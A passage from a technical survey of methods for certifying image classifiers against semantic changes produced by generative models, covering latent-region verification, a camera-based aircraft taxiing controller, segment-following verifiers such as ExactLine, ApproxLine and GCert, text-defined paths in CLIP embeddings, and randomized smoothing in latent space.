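|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder and classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-18 decoder and classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none proved |
| Inverted head, 32-number code | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
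| Inverted head, 392-number code | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The time saving is clear, but the larger number of proofs is harder to interpret because the two approaches certify different sets of images. With the small decoder, the verifier settled every problem and found 39 counterexamples, so loose bounds don't explain why there were only 61 proofs. The inverted head gave 99 proofs because the classifier has fewer failures on the new sets, not only because the verifier works better.

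Counterexamples are also less reliable, because a code that changes the label on the short path may decode to an image that the full classifier labels correctly. On the face dataset, 34% of counterexamples decoded to images that the full classifier also got wrong, compared with 85% for traffic signs. A short gradient search starting from the code found a valid counterexample nearby in all the face cases and raised the share for traffic signs to 92%.

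The method also handled a ResNet-18 that classifies traffic signs, a much larger network than those of Wu and colleagues. It proved 94 to 96 of 100 segments, taking two to four seconds each. The verifier analysed only the layers after the cut, which excluded most of the ResNet.

Whole regions were much harder to certify. When every coordinate of a 32-number code could move by the same amount, Hanspal and Lomuscio certified fewer than 10% of cases at a half-width of 0.01 and none at larger half-widths. Bounds can loosen only a little over the short path, so the regions more likely contain real changes of class. The code has to describe the whole picture, and in decoded samples, moving along some coordinates turned one kind of object into another. When Hanspal and Lomuscio varied only a coordinate trained to represent a single attribute or pose, many images were robust over almost its entire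 range.

This approach constrains the classifier's architecture and training. The head cannot change the number of dimensions, so the code must have as many dimensions as the features at the cut. A cut near the end gives a short code, but those features may no longer hold enough information to reconstruct the image. An earlier cut keeps more information but makes the code longer and leaves more layers to verify. If no cut in an existing classifier works, its owner may have to retrain it together with the head and decoder. Training coordinates for particular attributes also requires images labeled with those attributes. An external generator, by contrast, makes it possible to certify a finished classifier without modifying it.

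### An aircraft taxiing controller

A generator can also supply the images for a system that acts repeatedly, such as a controller that steers by camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) verifies a network that keeps a light aircraft on a runway while taxiing at 5 metres per second. (Sydney Katz, who led this work, is not the Katz of *Reluplex*.) The network takes an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A simple rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

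They trained a conditional GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. It takes p, θ and a latent code of two numbers, which represent other variation, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. It outputs an 8-by-16-pixel grey image, the format the controller requires. The generator and controller together form a network with four inputs, compared with 128 for the controller alone.

The first generator was a convolutional GAN, which most verifiers of the time could not process. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to reproduce its images. They also tried training the small network directly as a GAN, but it learned to produce only views between the dashes on the runway. A proof based on that generator would not have covered images in which a dash is clearly visible.

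The proof divides the combinations of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For every cell, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles that any position in the cell and any latent code can cause. It uses DeepZ, which tracks how neurons depend on shared inputs, and repeatedly splits the four inputs until these bounds are accurate to 0.0001. The equations of motion then give all the cells the aircraft might reach in the next time step. A cell is safe if no chain of these steps leads off the runway.

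Each step accounts for every latent code, so the guarantee holds even if the runway's appearance changes arbitrarily from one image to the next. Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10°, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there. The proof was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point away from the centre.

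Codes near the edge of the latent box often gave images with visible faults, so the researchers cut the range of each latent number from ±1 to ±0.8. This hardly affected how well the generator matched the training images, but the proof therefore applies only to the smaller box. It also covers only one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and no other weather or times of day.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications behind this result. The verified version used images of 128 values, while the original colour camera images were 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 values. It also used a small generator. Katz and colleagues obtained a strong guarantee about behaviour over time, but only for very small images.

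### The present scale

The yearly verification competition includes some problems with generators. Kaulen and colleagues list the benchmarks cgan and dist-shift for 2025. The 2025 rules capped the combined time limits of a benchmark's problems at six hours, which favours problems that a verifier can settle in minutes.

The tools have improved since Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on eight processor threads. The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds on a graphics card. It can also branch on sigmoids and other curved functions as well as on ReLUs, so it is no longer limited to one fixed set of bounds for each sigmoid. CORA, another competitor, splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

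It is less clear how much these improvements increase the size of generator a verifier can handle. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the classifiers they could verify were smaller than popular ones such as ResNet. Robey's dissertation repeats this statement, but in a chapter that reprints the 2022 paper, so it isn't evidence about newer tools. The networks in that paper were very small. The smallest generator-classifier pair for MNIST had 264 ReLUs and 784 sigmoids. The CIFAR-10 generators had about 4,100 ReLUs, and the classifiers had only three filters in each convolutional layer.

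Wong and Kolter's learned sets are much larger than any region certified here. Their MNIST model has a radius of 14 in 128 dimensions, whereas Wu and colleagues certified average radii of 0.12 to 0.16 in eight dimensions. The units differ between generators, so the ratio is not exact, but this is unlikely to account for a factor of about 100. For now, deterministic proofs over whole latent regions are practical when the latent code is short and either the region or the networks are small.

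Diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in many steps, would be even harder to verify. Each step runs a large network, so 50 steps of a 20-layer network amount to 1,000 layers. The starting noise also has as many numbers as the image, or as a compressed version of it, which removes the advantage of a short code. The deterministic proofs described above use variational autoencoders, GANs or an inverted encoding head, and none uses a diffusion model.

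## Certifying along a path in latent or embedding space

A latent region is hard to verify because its codes can vary in many directions at once. A path such as z₀ + t·v, where moving along v thickens the fog in the generated image, is far easier to verify because only t varies.

The codes on such a path form a straight line segment, but the images usually form a curve because the generator is not linear. The image halfway along is then not simply a blend of the two end images.

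### Following a segment through the network

A linear layer turns a straight segment into another. A ReLU layer can bend the segment, but only where the input of some ReLU crosses zero. A network built from such layers therefore turns a segment into a chain of straight pieces, and a program can store the whole chain by recording its corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, call this computation ExactLine.

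Suppose a ReLU's input is q at the start of a segment and r at the end. It crosses zero at a fraction

−q / (r − q)

of the way along, provided that this fraction lies between 0 and 1. ExactLine computes the fraction for every ReLU in the layer, cuts the segment at those points and treats each piece as a new segment for the next layer. It also handles max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several inputs, by cutting wherever a different input becomes the largest.

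Suppose the generator G(z) = (ReLU(z), ReLU(1 − z)) produces two-pixel images, and the classifier's margin is f(x) = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. The code z runs from −1 to 2, and the original image is at z = 2, where the margin is positive. The first ReLU's input crosses zero at z = 0, a third of the way along, and the second's crosses zero at z = 1, two thirds of the way along, so the chain has three pieces.

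| Codes | Images | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| z from −1 to 0 | from (0, 2) to (0, 1) | z − 0.5, rising from −1.5 to −0.5 |
| z from 0 to 1 | from (0, 1) to (1, 0) | 2z − 0.5, rising from −0.5 to 1.5 |
| z from 1 to 2 | from (1, 0) to (2, 0) | z + 0.5, rising from 1.5 to 2.5 |

The margin changes sign once, at z = 0.25, a quarter of the way along the middle piece. The classifier therefore keeps its label for codes between 0.25 and 2, which is 1.75 of the segment's 3 units, or 58.3%. This result is exact and also shows where the label changes.

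### Why a segment costs less than a region

A layer of n ReLUs can cut each piece of the segment in at most n places, so ℓ such layers produce at most (n + 1)^ℓ pieces. With three layers of 100 ReLUs, the limit is about a million. In the same network, a verifier covering a whole region of inputs may have to consider up to 2^300 patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. The brute-force estimate of running time is also lower for a segment, because its exponent is proportional to the number of input dimensions and a segment has only one.

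The limit on the chain's length still grows exponentially with the number of layers, but chains in practice are far shorter because most ReLUs never cross zero along a given segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ExactLine often finishes within seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. Apart from rounding, ExactLine is sound and complete for the segment.

A finite sample can miss behavior that ExactLine finds. One test of an aircraft collision-avoidance network simulated a head-on encounter and varied only the distance to the other aircraft. ExactLine found a stretch where the network advises "strong left" in the middle of a longer stretch of "weak left". A plot made from sample points did not show it, and nobody could have known beforehand how closely to space the points.

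### Merging short pieces into boxes

Generators make the chains much longer because they have to bend a segment many times to follow a realistic sequence of images. Better generators tend to produce more pieces. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) used a decoder with 74,128 neurons followed by a classifier with 24,676 neurons, and exact computation often exhausted the graphics card's 12 gigabytes of memory.

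Their verifier, ApproxLine, saves memory by approximating where that loses the least precision. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), the published version, calls the verifier GenProve. Before each convolutional layer, ApproxLine encloses runs of short neighbouring pieces of the chain in boxes. A box needs only two corner points, however many pieces it replaces. Long pieces remain as segments, because a box around a long diagonal piece would contain many points far from the chain. From then on, ApproxLine propagates the segments exactly and the boxes with interval bounds.

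Each piece has a weight equal to the share of the original segment it represents. Cutting a piece divides its weight in proportion to length, and merging pieces adds their weights. At the output, ApproxLine divides the remaining segments exactly into parts with the right label and parts without it. A box counts towards the lower bound only if every point in it has the right label, and towards the upper bound if at least one point does.

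In the two-pixel example, each of the three pieces has a weight of one third. Suppose ApproxLine replaces the middle piece, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with its bounding box. The margin ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 over that box, so its label is undecided. The first piece is entirely negative and the last entirely positive, so the share that keeps its label is between 33.3% and 66.7%. Merging the first two pieces into one box saves more memory but widens the range to between 33.3% and 100%. Both ranges contain the true value, 58.3%. When a chain has many thousands of pieces, the undecided boxes can have so little total weight that the lower and upper bounds are almost equal.

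These bounds are deterministic, so the probability that a code drawn uniformly from the segment keeps the label certainly lies between them. An interval estimated from random samples would contain that probability only with a stated confidence.

### Speed and precision on faces

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young". They trained an autoencoder on 64 by 64 versions of the photographs and a separate network to detect the attributes. They chose 100 pairs of photographs whose attribute labels all matched, and joined the autoencoder's codes for each pair with a line segment. They then bounded the share of the segment on which the detector's prediction stays the same, averaged over attributes and pairs.

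On average, ApproxLine took under 30 seconds and gave upper and lower bounds less than 0.002 apart. The other methods had up to 60 seconds, and a run that timed out or ran out of memory counted as bounds of 0 and 1. Exact computation often ran out of memory. Random sampling often ran out of time, which is unsurprising because an interval of width 0.002 at the chosen confidence of 99.99% takes nearly four million samples when the true share is one half. With similar networks for MNIST, exact computation no longer ran out of memory but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

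Methods that enclose the whole set of images in one convex shape proved nothing on either dataset. A convex set that contains two images also contains their average, and the average of two faces in different poses looks like a double exposure. Bounds on rotation failed for the same reason when the range of angles was not split.

Convex methods can still be useful on segments, since a verifier can split a segment into short parts. Hanspal and Lomuscio's verifier handled segments in smaller networks, so ApproxLine's advantage is clearest for networks that are large but still piecewise linear.

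### Turned heads and added moustaches

To represent a change of pose, Mirman and colleagues encoded a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then joined the two codes with a line segment. Images decoded from points along the segment show the head at intermediate angles. None of the detector's 40 attributes describes pose, so its predictions should not change along the segment. Using ApproxLine, they proved that the predictions for at least 32 of the 40 attributes stay the same at every point.

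For the remaining attributes, the useful result is the share of the segment on which the detector's answer is right. The upper and lower bounds on this share differed by less than 0.000003, and each took 30 to 50 seconds to compute. The bounds were computed for four autoencoders, so they can be used to compare generators as well as detectors.

Another experiment added a moustache to a face. From about 80,000 training photographs, the researchers computed a latent vector m that represents a moustache, then verified the segment from the face's code z₀ to z₀ + 2m. They proved that the answers for 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stay constant along the segment. The answer for "no beard" changed, keeping its original value on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment.

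That last result does not identify which network is at fault. The detector may mistake a thick moustache for a beard, or the vector m may add some beard along with the moustache, because many men in the photographs have both. Mirman and colleagues explain that one can check a generator with a trusted detector or a detector with a trusted generator, but if neither is trusted, the result measures only whether the two agree. Each of these two experiments also used a single photograph, so they show that the verifier works at this scale but provide little evidence about how face-attribute detectors behave in general.

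### What a certified share depends on

A certified share depends on how likely each code is, unlike a certificate that the label is constant on the whole segment. In the two-pixel example, with the images and classifier fixed, the share is 58.3% if every code between −1 and 2 is equally likely. It falls to 46% if the codes instead follow the generator's Gaussian prior, restricted to the same segment, because codes near zero are then more likely and many of them have the wrong label. If we weight the codes by how far the image moves in pixel space, the share is 60%.

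The share also depends on the endpoints. Extending the end of the segment from z = 2 to z = 5 adds only codes that keep the label, which raises the uniform share from 58.3% to 79.2% without any change in the classifier. Two published shares are therefore comparable only if they use the same path, endpoints and weighting.

Mirman and colleagues use the uniform distribution, which is convenient because every piece of a uniform segment is itself uniform. Their definitions allow other distributions, but using them requires tracking a distribution on each piece. A user who knew how often each density of fog occurs on a given road could use those frequencies as weights. Without them, "90% of the fog path is certified" does not estimate how often the car will read the sign correctly. The failures may all lie in the densest tenth of the path, and fog that dense is rare in one region and common on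 winter mornings in another. The certified share is also of little use against an attacker, who would choose a code from the failing part.

### GCert: directions from the generator itself

Interpolating between two photographs changes everything that differs between them. A face and its mirror image, for example, differ in pose, but also in the direction of the light and the side where the hair is parted. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023), Yuan, Wang and Su criticise GenProve's interpolations and propose GCert, which represents each semantic change as a direction in latent space. They want the latent space to have two properties, which they call independence and continuity.

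Independence means that moving in one direction changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. GCert looks for such directions in the generator's Jacobian J, a table of how fast each pixel value changes with each number in the code. A small step tv in latent space changes the image by roughly

t·Jv.

A factorization of J can separate directions whose effects on the image do not overlap. Consider a generator with two latent numbers and two pixels. Increasing the first latent number by one unit raises the pixels by 2 and 1. Increasing the second by one unit raises the first pixel by 2 and lowers the second by 1. The step (1, 1) therefore changes the pixels by (4, 0), and the step (1, −1) changes them by (0, 2), so each of these directions affects only one pixel. They are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, so a program can compute them from J alone. In a face generator, one such direction would ideally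 open the eyes and another would turn the head.

This procedure needs no paired photographs or attribute labels. However, the factorization uses only pixels, so someone still has to look at the images to decide that a direction closes the eyes and changes nothing else. The Jacobian also describes the generator only near the code at which it was computed, so a direction that affects only the eyes there may alter the mouth farther from that code.

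Continuity means that the image changes steadily as the code moves, and GCert encourages it with an extra penalty during the generator's training. Without it, the generated images might show clear air for most of a segment and then switch to dense fog within a very short stretch. The segment would still contain every intermediate density of fog, but almost all of its length would represent the two extremes, so a share measured along it would barely reflect moderate fog.

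GCert also uses ReLUs in the generator's output layer instead of the usual sigmoid or tanh. This makes the generator and classifier together piecewise linear, so the methods for following a segment apply to the composed network. However, users have to train a generator with this penalty and output layer rather than use an existing one.

### What GCert's bounds cover

DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues built for transformations defined by formulas, such as rotation, must enclose the images that the rotation formula produces, whereas GCert's bounds enclose the images that its generator produces. A generator that rotated the digits too little would give narrow bounds, so comparing the widths of the two methods' bounds is fair only if the generator reproduces rotation accurately. Whether GCert's soundness argument guarantees that accuracy is a separate question.

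Following a segment can also give a tolerance, meaning how far an image can move in a given direction before the label changes. The method finds where the label first changes directly, without trying one radius after another.

Yuan and colleagues' approach extends to changes that have no such formula, including changes in facial attributes and weather. But a certificate along one fog direction covers only a single line of codes, while the fog certificates of Wu and colleagues cover an eight-dimensional region.

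### Paths defined by two text prompts

GCert and GenProve both need a generator that has learned the change in question. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, do without one by describing the change in words. (Peiyu Yang, who led this work, is not the Yang of the FGV verifier.)

A vision-language model such as CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each returns an embedding, here a unit vector, and training moves the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together. To classify a photograph, the model compares the photograph's embedding z with the embedding u_c of a prompt for each label c, such as "a photo of a gyoza". It predicts the label with the largest inner product ⟨z, u_c⟩.

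Two further prompts specify the change. One describes the starting point and the other the target, for instance "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings span a plane. Let e₁ be the embedding of the starting prompt and e₂ the unit vector in the plane at right angles to it. The method splits the photograph's embedding into a part of length r inside the plane and a remainder z⊥ perpendicular to it, then rotates only the part inside:

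γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥.

The angle φ starts at the photograph's position in the plane and ends at the angle of either the target prompt or a reference image that shows the target. The remainder z⊥ stays fixed, on the assumption that it holds everything about the photograph that the two prompts do not mention. Yang and colleagues use prompts that differ in a single word, because any other difference in wording would also tilt the plane.

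Since the score for each label is an inner product, the margin between labels c and c′ along the path is

A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C are fixed numbers computed from the embeddings. Finding where it equals zero is school trigonometry. The method solves this equation for every pair of labels, sorts the solutions and checks which label wins between each pair of neighbouring angles. The result divides the whole path into stretches with a constant label, so the certificate is sound and complete for this path. The image encoder runs once, at the start, and its size does not affect the difficulty of the proof.

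Suppose there are only two labels, the path runs from 0° to 60°, and the margin at angle φ is 0.36 cos φ − 0.48 sin φ + 0.16. The margin starts at 0.52 and reaches zero at 52.3°, so the model's label stays the same over 52.3/60, or 87%, of the path.

One of the paper's examples uses a photograph of gyoza. As the embedding rotates towards "triangular", the label stays "gyoza" for 77% of the path and then becomes "samosa". The label changes to "dumplings" after 63% of the path towards "soft", and it stays "gyoza" along the whole path towards "on a plate". These percentages assume that every angle on the path is equally likely.

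The certificate covers a sequence of embeddings, and no images are generated from them. The pictures in the paper are photographs from the dataset whose embeddings lie closest to the end of the path. It is an assumption, untested in the proof, that the image encoder would map a real photograph of triangular gyoza to a point on or near the path. With a generator, one can at least look at the images that a certificate covers.

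### Allowing for a mismatch between words and images

Yang and colleagues partly address this with a misalignment budget δ. They require the label to be the same for every embedding within distance δ of the path. Since the score is linear, the label at angle φ is safe if its margin over every rival c′ exceeds

δ‖u_c − u_c′‖₂.

In the example above, suppose the two label embeddings are 1.02 apart. A budget of 0.1 then requires a margin of at least 0.102. The margin is that large only up to 42.4°, so the certified share falls from 87% to 71%.

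A budget of 1 or more certifies nothing, because all embeddings have length 1 and the margin between two labels is therefore never greater than ‖u_c − u_c′‖₂. Two unit vectors at a distance of 1 have an inner product of 0.5. If matching images and captions typically have an inner product below 0.5, a budget chosen to cover the distance between them certifies nothing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes conservative when image and text embeddings are far apart.

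They tried a range of budgets on part of ImageNet and sampled embeddings within each one, rather than estimating the real mismatch, which would have required extra annotation. On the certified parts of the paths, the label almost always stayed the same. This result agrees with the proof but does not show how large δ should be for real photographs.

### Testing the text-defined paths

To test whether the paths follow the intended change, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of images that show it gradually, such as a samosa becoming rounder. They embedded these images and fitted an arc through the embeddings. They then compared the share of the arc that keeps its label with the same share for the text-defined path. If the shares are 80% and 70%, the discrepancy is 10 points.

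The baseline was ExactLine, applied to the straight line in pixel space between the first and last images of a sequence. Moving along this line gradually fades one image into the other. The table shows the average discrepancy in percentage points for some of the comparisons, all with one version of CLIP. Multimodal language models generated the sequences in the first three rows, and the last three rows use real photographs.

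| Images and change | ExactLine (cross-fade) | Target set by text | Target set by image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, texture | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Flowers, shape | 19.3 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Food, colour | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Cars, colour | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Aircraft, background | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |

The text-defined path is usually closer to the reference than the cross-fade, and a target image usually brings it closer still. With a text target, the method did worse than the baseline in at least three comparisons, two of which appear in the table, although the paper calls the improvement consistent. For aircraft viewpoint, the error is above 25 points with either kind of target, so a certified share of 70% might correspond to less than 45% or more than 95% on the reference arc.

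The evidence is also weaker than the averages suggest. A cross-fade is an easy baseline to beat, because it produces double exposures for any change of shape or viewpoint. Several of the paper's comparisons have a discrepancy of exactly zero, which can happen when the label never changes on the reference arc. Yang and colleagues note that such cases reveal little about whether the method finds the right boundary. Several things vary at once in the real photographs, so they used the vision-language model to rank the images by similarity to the prompts. The reference sequences therefore depend partly on the same text embeddings that define the path under test, which favours the text-based method.

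The researchers also checked whether the similarity between prompts matches their similarity to an image. For each ImageNet photograph, they took the best-matching prompt in a family, such as a list of colours, and ranked the other prompts twice, first by similarity to that prompt and then by similarity to the photograph. In every family, the two rankings matched almost perfectly for some photographs, but the agreement varied between photographs and between kinds of change. A user could run this check on a few photographs before relying on a pair of prompts.

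The method's main advantage is that anyone can specify a new change by typing a sentence. This makes it useful for finding which changes a model is sensitive to, or for comparing wordings of the label prompts. Yang and colleagues intend the results to complement application-specific testing, and warn against treating them as a guarantee for safety-critical uses or for every real-world change.

### Combined changes and everything beside the line

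A path covers one change at a time, and certificates for separate changes do not cover those changes combined. Suppose z₁ thickens the fog on the road sign, z₂ darkens the scene, and the classifier's margin is 1 − z₁ − z₂. As z₁ runs from 0 to 0.8 with z₂ fixed at 0, the margin never falls below 0.2. The same holds when z₂ varies and z₁ is fixed at 0, so both paths are fully certified. But in dense fog at dusk, where z₁ and z₂ are both 0.8, the margin is −0.6 and the classifier misreads the sign.

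A diagonal path would expose this failure, but it covers only one ratio of fog to darkness. A code of eight numbers has 28 pairs of coordinates, the two coordinates in each pair can change in infinitely many ratios, and some failures may need three or more changes together. Any finite number of certified segments has zero volume in an eight-dimensional region.

A certificate for a segment also doesn't cover the codes right beside it. Fog with a slightly bluer tint, or the same fog with a trace of camera blur, may have a code just off the line. Yang's misalignment budget extends the certificate to a tube around the path, which is easy there because only inner products remain after the image encoder. Latent codes must still pass through the generator and the classifier, so covering a tube of them means verifying a region again, with the looser bounds that entails.

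Sotoudeh and Thakur laid many line segments across the aircraft network's space of possible encounters and plotted the results together. The plot revealed an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could cause a weak left turn, towards the intruder. Even with many lines, the method gives no guarantee for positions between them.

A failure on a segment disproves robustness for any region that contains the segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore suggest running ExactLine as a quick search for counterexamples before starting a slower verifier that covers the whole region.

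## Randomized smoothing in latent space

Randomized smoothing can certify a full latent ball even for networks too large for deterministic verifiers, because it only runs the networks and doesn't analyse their layers. But its certificate is probabilistic and applies to a majority vote under noise rather than to the original classifier.

### The theorem

Fix a photograph x and write F(u) for the label that the composed network gives to the latent code u, in the standardised coordinates where the prior is a standard Gaussian. The smoothed classifier returns the label that F is most likely to give to u + δ, where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. (This σ is the scale of the added noise, not the prior's spread σ(x).)

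Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the theorem that latent smoothing relies on. (Jeremy Cohen, who led this work, is not the Cohen of Super-DeepG.) Suppose the top label has a probability p above one half when the noise is centred on u. Then the vote stays the same for every move shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 this value is 2.33, so noise of scale 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16. If a separate upper bound q on the runner-up's probability is available, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

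The proof looks for the classifier that would lose its majority soonest. Among all classifiers that give the top label with probability p around u, the worst one for a given move has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from u. After a move of length d, the top label's probability under this classifier is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which stays above one half as long as d < σΦ⁻¹(p). No other classifier can do worse. Cohen and colleagues also show that the result is tight, since the probabilities alone cannot justify a larger ball.

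The theorem assumes nothing about F, so it holds with a generator in front of the classifier. It also holds with sigmoid outputs, which are difficult for deterministic verifiers. The generator could even be a diffusion model, although a 50-step model would need 5 million network runs for 100,000 samples.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it usually lowers p. In the original experiments, which added noise to the pixels of ImageNet photographs, noise of scale 0.25 gave a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. Noise of scale 1 gave a certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3 and an ordinary accuracy of 44%.

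### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it from samples. It first draws 100 noisy codes and picks the most common label. It then draws 100,000 new codes, counts how often that label appears, and computes a lower confidence bound on p. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains. The second batch has to be new because the label chosen as most common in the first batch tends to be overrepresented there.

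Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability to 0.001. If 99,000 of the 100,000 samples agree, the lower bound on p is about 0.989, and the radius falls from 2.33σ to 2.29σ. For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the vote can change, so we would expect up to ten such errors over 10,000 test images.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n samples agree, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n), so the radius is at most 2.46σ for 1,000 samples, 3.20σ for 10,000 and 3.81σ for 100,000. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million samples. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds, and in latent space every sample also has to pass through the generator.

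The deployed system also has to classify by vote, though with fewer samples. On ImageNet, a vote with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of images because no label was far enough ahead. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius, where the correct label may have only slightly more than half the probability. A vote with unlimited samples would still be correct there, but the system will often abstain.

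### Noise that leaves the generator's training region

Long latent codes make smoothing difficult. In k dimensions, the noise has a typical length of σ√k, while the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), which does not grow with k. For k = 128 and p = 0.99, the typical distance from the centre to a sampled code is about 4.9 times the certified radius.

Certifying the ball of radius 12.5 that contains 95% of a 128-dimensional prior requires σ = 12.5/2.33 ≈ 5.4 at p = 0.99. The sampled codes then have a typical norm of 61, compared with 11.3 under the prior. The chance that a sampled code falls inside the ball is less than 10^−62, so the vote depends almost entirely on images from codes far outside the region where the generator was trained.

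The table repeats the calculation for other code lengths, each time for the ball that contains 95% of the prior.

| Numbers in the code | Typical norm under the prior | Noise scale needed at p = 0.99 | Typical norm of sampled codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 3.9 | 31 |
| 128 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 61 |
| 256 | 16.0 | 7.4 | 118 |

A more confident classifier helps only a little. If all 100,000 samples agree, the noise scale needed for the 128-dimensional ball falls to 3.3, but the typical norm is still 37. Keeping the noise at the prior's own scale, σ = 1, avoids the problem but limits the radius to at most 3.81. A ball of that size contains about 10^−37 of the prior's probability mass, though it may contain the codes of many real changes.

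The theorem still holds, because it does not require the sampled images to look realistic. But a high p is hard to get. In pixel space, Cohen and colleagues train the classifier on noisy images, because natural images and heavily noised ones hardly overlap. The same remedy works in latent space if the generator's output still shows what is in the photograph. A conditional generator receives x directly and may preserve the object even when the code is extreme. It may also ignore many coordinates of the code, so that noise in them has little effect. However, its training does not ensure either at norms of 61.

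### Image corruptions and lighting

Wong and Kolter use the same sampling procedure, but they draw the noise in latent space and pass it through the generator with the clean image before classifying the result. They also train the classifier on images made this way. This produced classifiers that are certifiably robust to their twelve CIFAR-10 corruptions, and networks that label the material at each point of a scene and are certifiably robust to changes in lighting.

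For the corruptions, they evaluate robustness at radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain the codes of a quarter, a half and three quarters of the corrupted images. At p = 0.99, these radii need noise scales of 1.2, 1.7 and 4.4. Each code has roughly 500 numbers, so the sampled codes have typical norms of about 26, 38 and 98, compared with 22 under the prior. Smoothing at the largest radius therefore relies on codes more than four times as long as those of the prior.

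Certifying the full lighting set is even harder. The set has a radius of 17 in 256 dimensions, which requires a noise scale of 7.3. At that scale, sampled codes have a typical norm of 117, about seven times that of codes drawn from the prior.

### Ellipsoids of named face attributes

Adding noise along only a few directions avoids long noise vectors. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) does this with StyleGAN, a face generator whose codes have 512 numbers. It uses five directions found by an earlier method, InterFaceGAN, which correspond to pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses, so a change is a list of five numbers, δ₁ to δ₅. In five dimensions, noise of scale σ has a typical length of 2.2σ, slightly less than the certified radius at p = 0.99.

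A ball treats the same distance in each direction as equally harmless, but a face can change much more in its smile than in its apparent gender before it seems to be a different person. The researchers inspected many generated faces and set a limit ε for each attribute: 0.8 for smile, 0.2 for gender and 0.5 for each of the others. They define the identity-preserving changes as those with

(δ₁/ε₁)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ 1.

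This set is an ellipsoid. It includes half the permitted change in pose combined with half the permitted change in smile (a sum of 0.5), but not the full change in both (a sum of 2).

To certify an ellipsoid, the method uses noise with a different scale in each direction. Dividing each coordinate by its noise scale turns the noise into an ordinary Gaussian and the ellipsoid into a ball, so the theorem applies. If each attribute's noise scale is half its limit, the method certifies the entire identity-preserving region when the correct identity has a probability of at least 97.7%, since Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2.

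Pérez and colleagues tested three existing face-recognition models, ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet, which had to pick the right person among 100,000 generated identities. They ran certification on 500 identities, using 100 samples to select each label and 10,000 to estimate its probability, with a failure probability of 0.001. They describe the certified accuracy within the identity-preserving region as "remarkably low".

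They conclude that stronger attacks could fool the models, although their own attacks within the region had fooled ArcFace on only about 15% of faces. That conclusion does not follow, because p can be too low under noise for a certificate even if every image in the region gets the right label. A low p is unsurprising, since nobody had trained these models on noisy latent codes. The certificates also apply to the smoothed models, whereas the attacks targeted the original ones.

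The average certified radius was smaller for ellipsoids than for balls, which the researchers suggest may be due to a poor choice of noise scales. But an ellipsoid's reported radius is that of a ball with the same volume, which does not measure how much of the identity-preserving region the ellipsoid covers. The region itself has an equal-volume radius of 0.46, but a ball needs a radius of 0.8 to contain it because the limit for smile is 0.8. An ellipsoid of the right shape can therefore cover the whole region with a smaller reported radius than a ball that leaves part of it out.

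### Latent moves and concept flips

Some semantic changes are discrete, such as adding or removing a stripe on a bird's wing. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) certify robustness to such changes separately from robustness to moves in latent space. They study concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first estimate a list of named attributes, called concepts, and then predict the label from that list. They ask whether this design makes a classifier more robust than a standard one built on the same network, ResNet-50.

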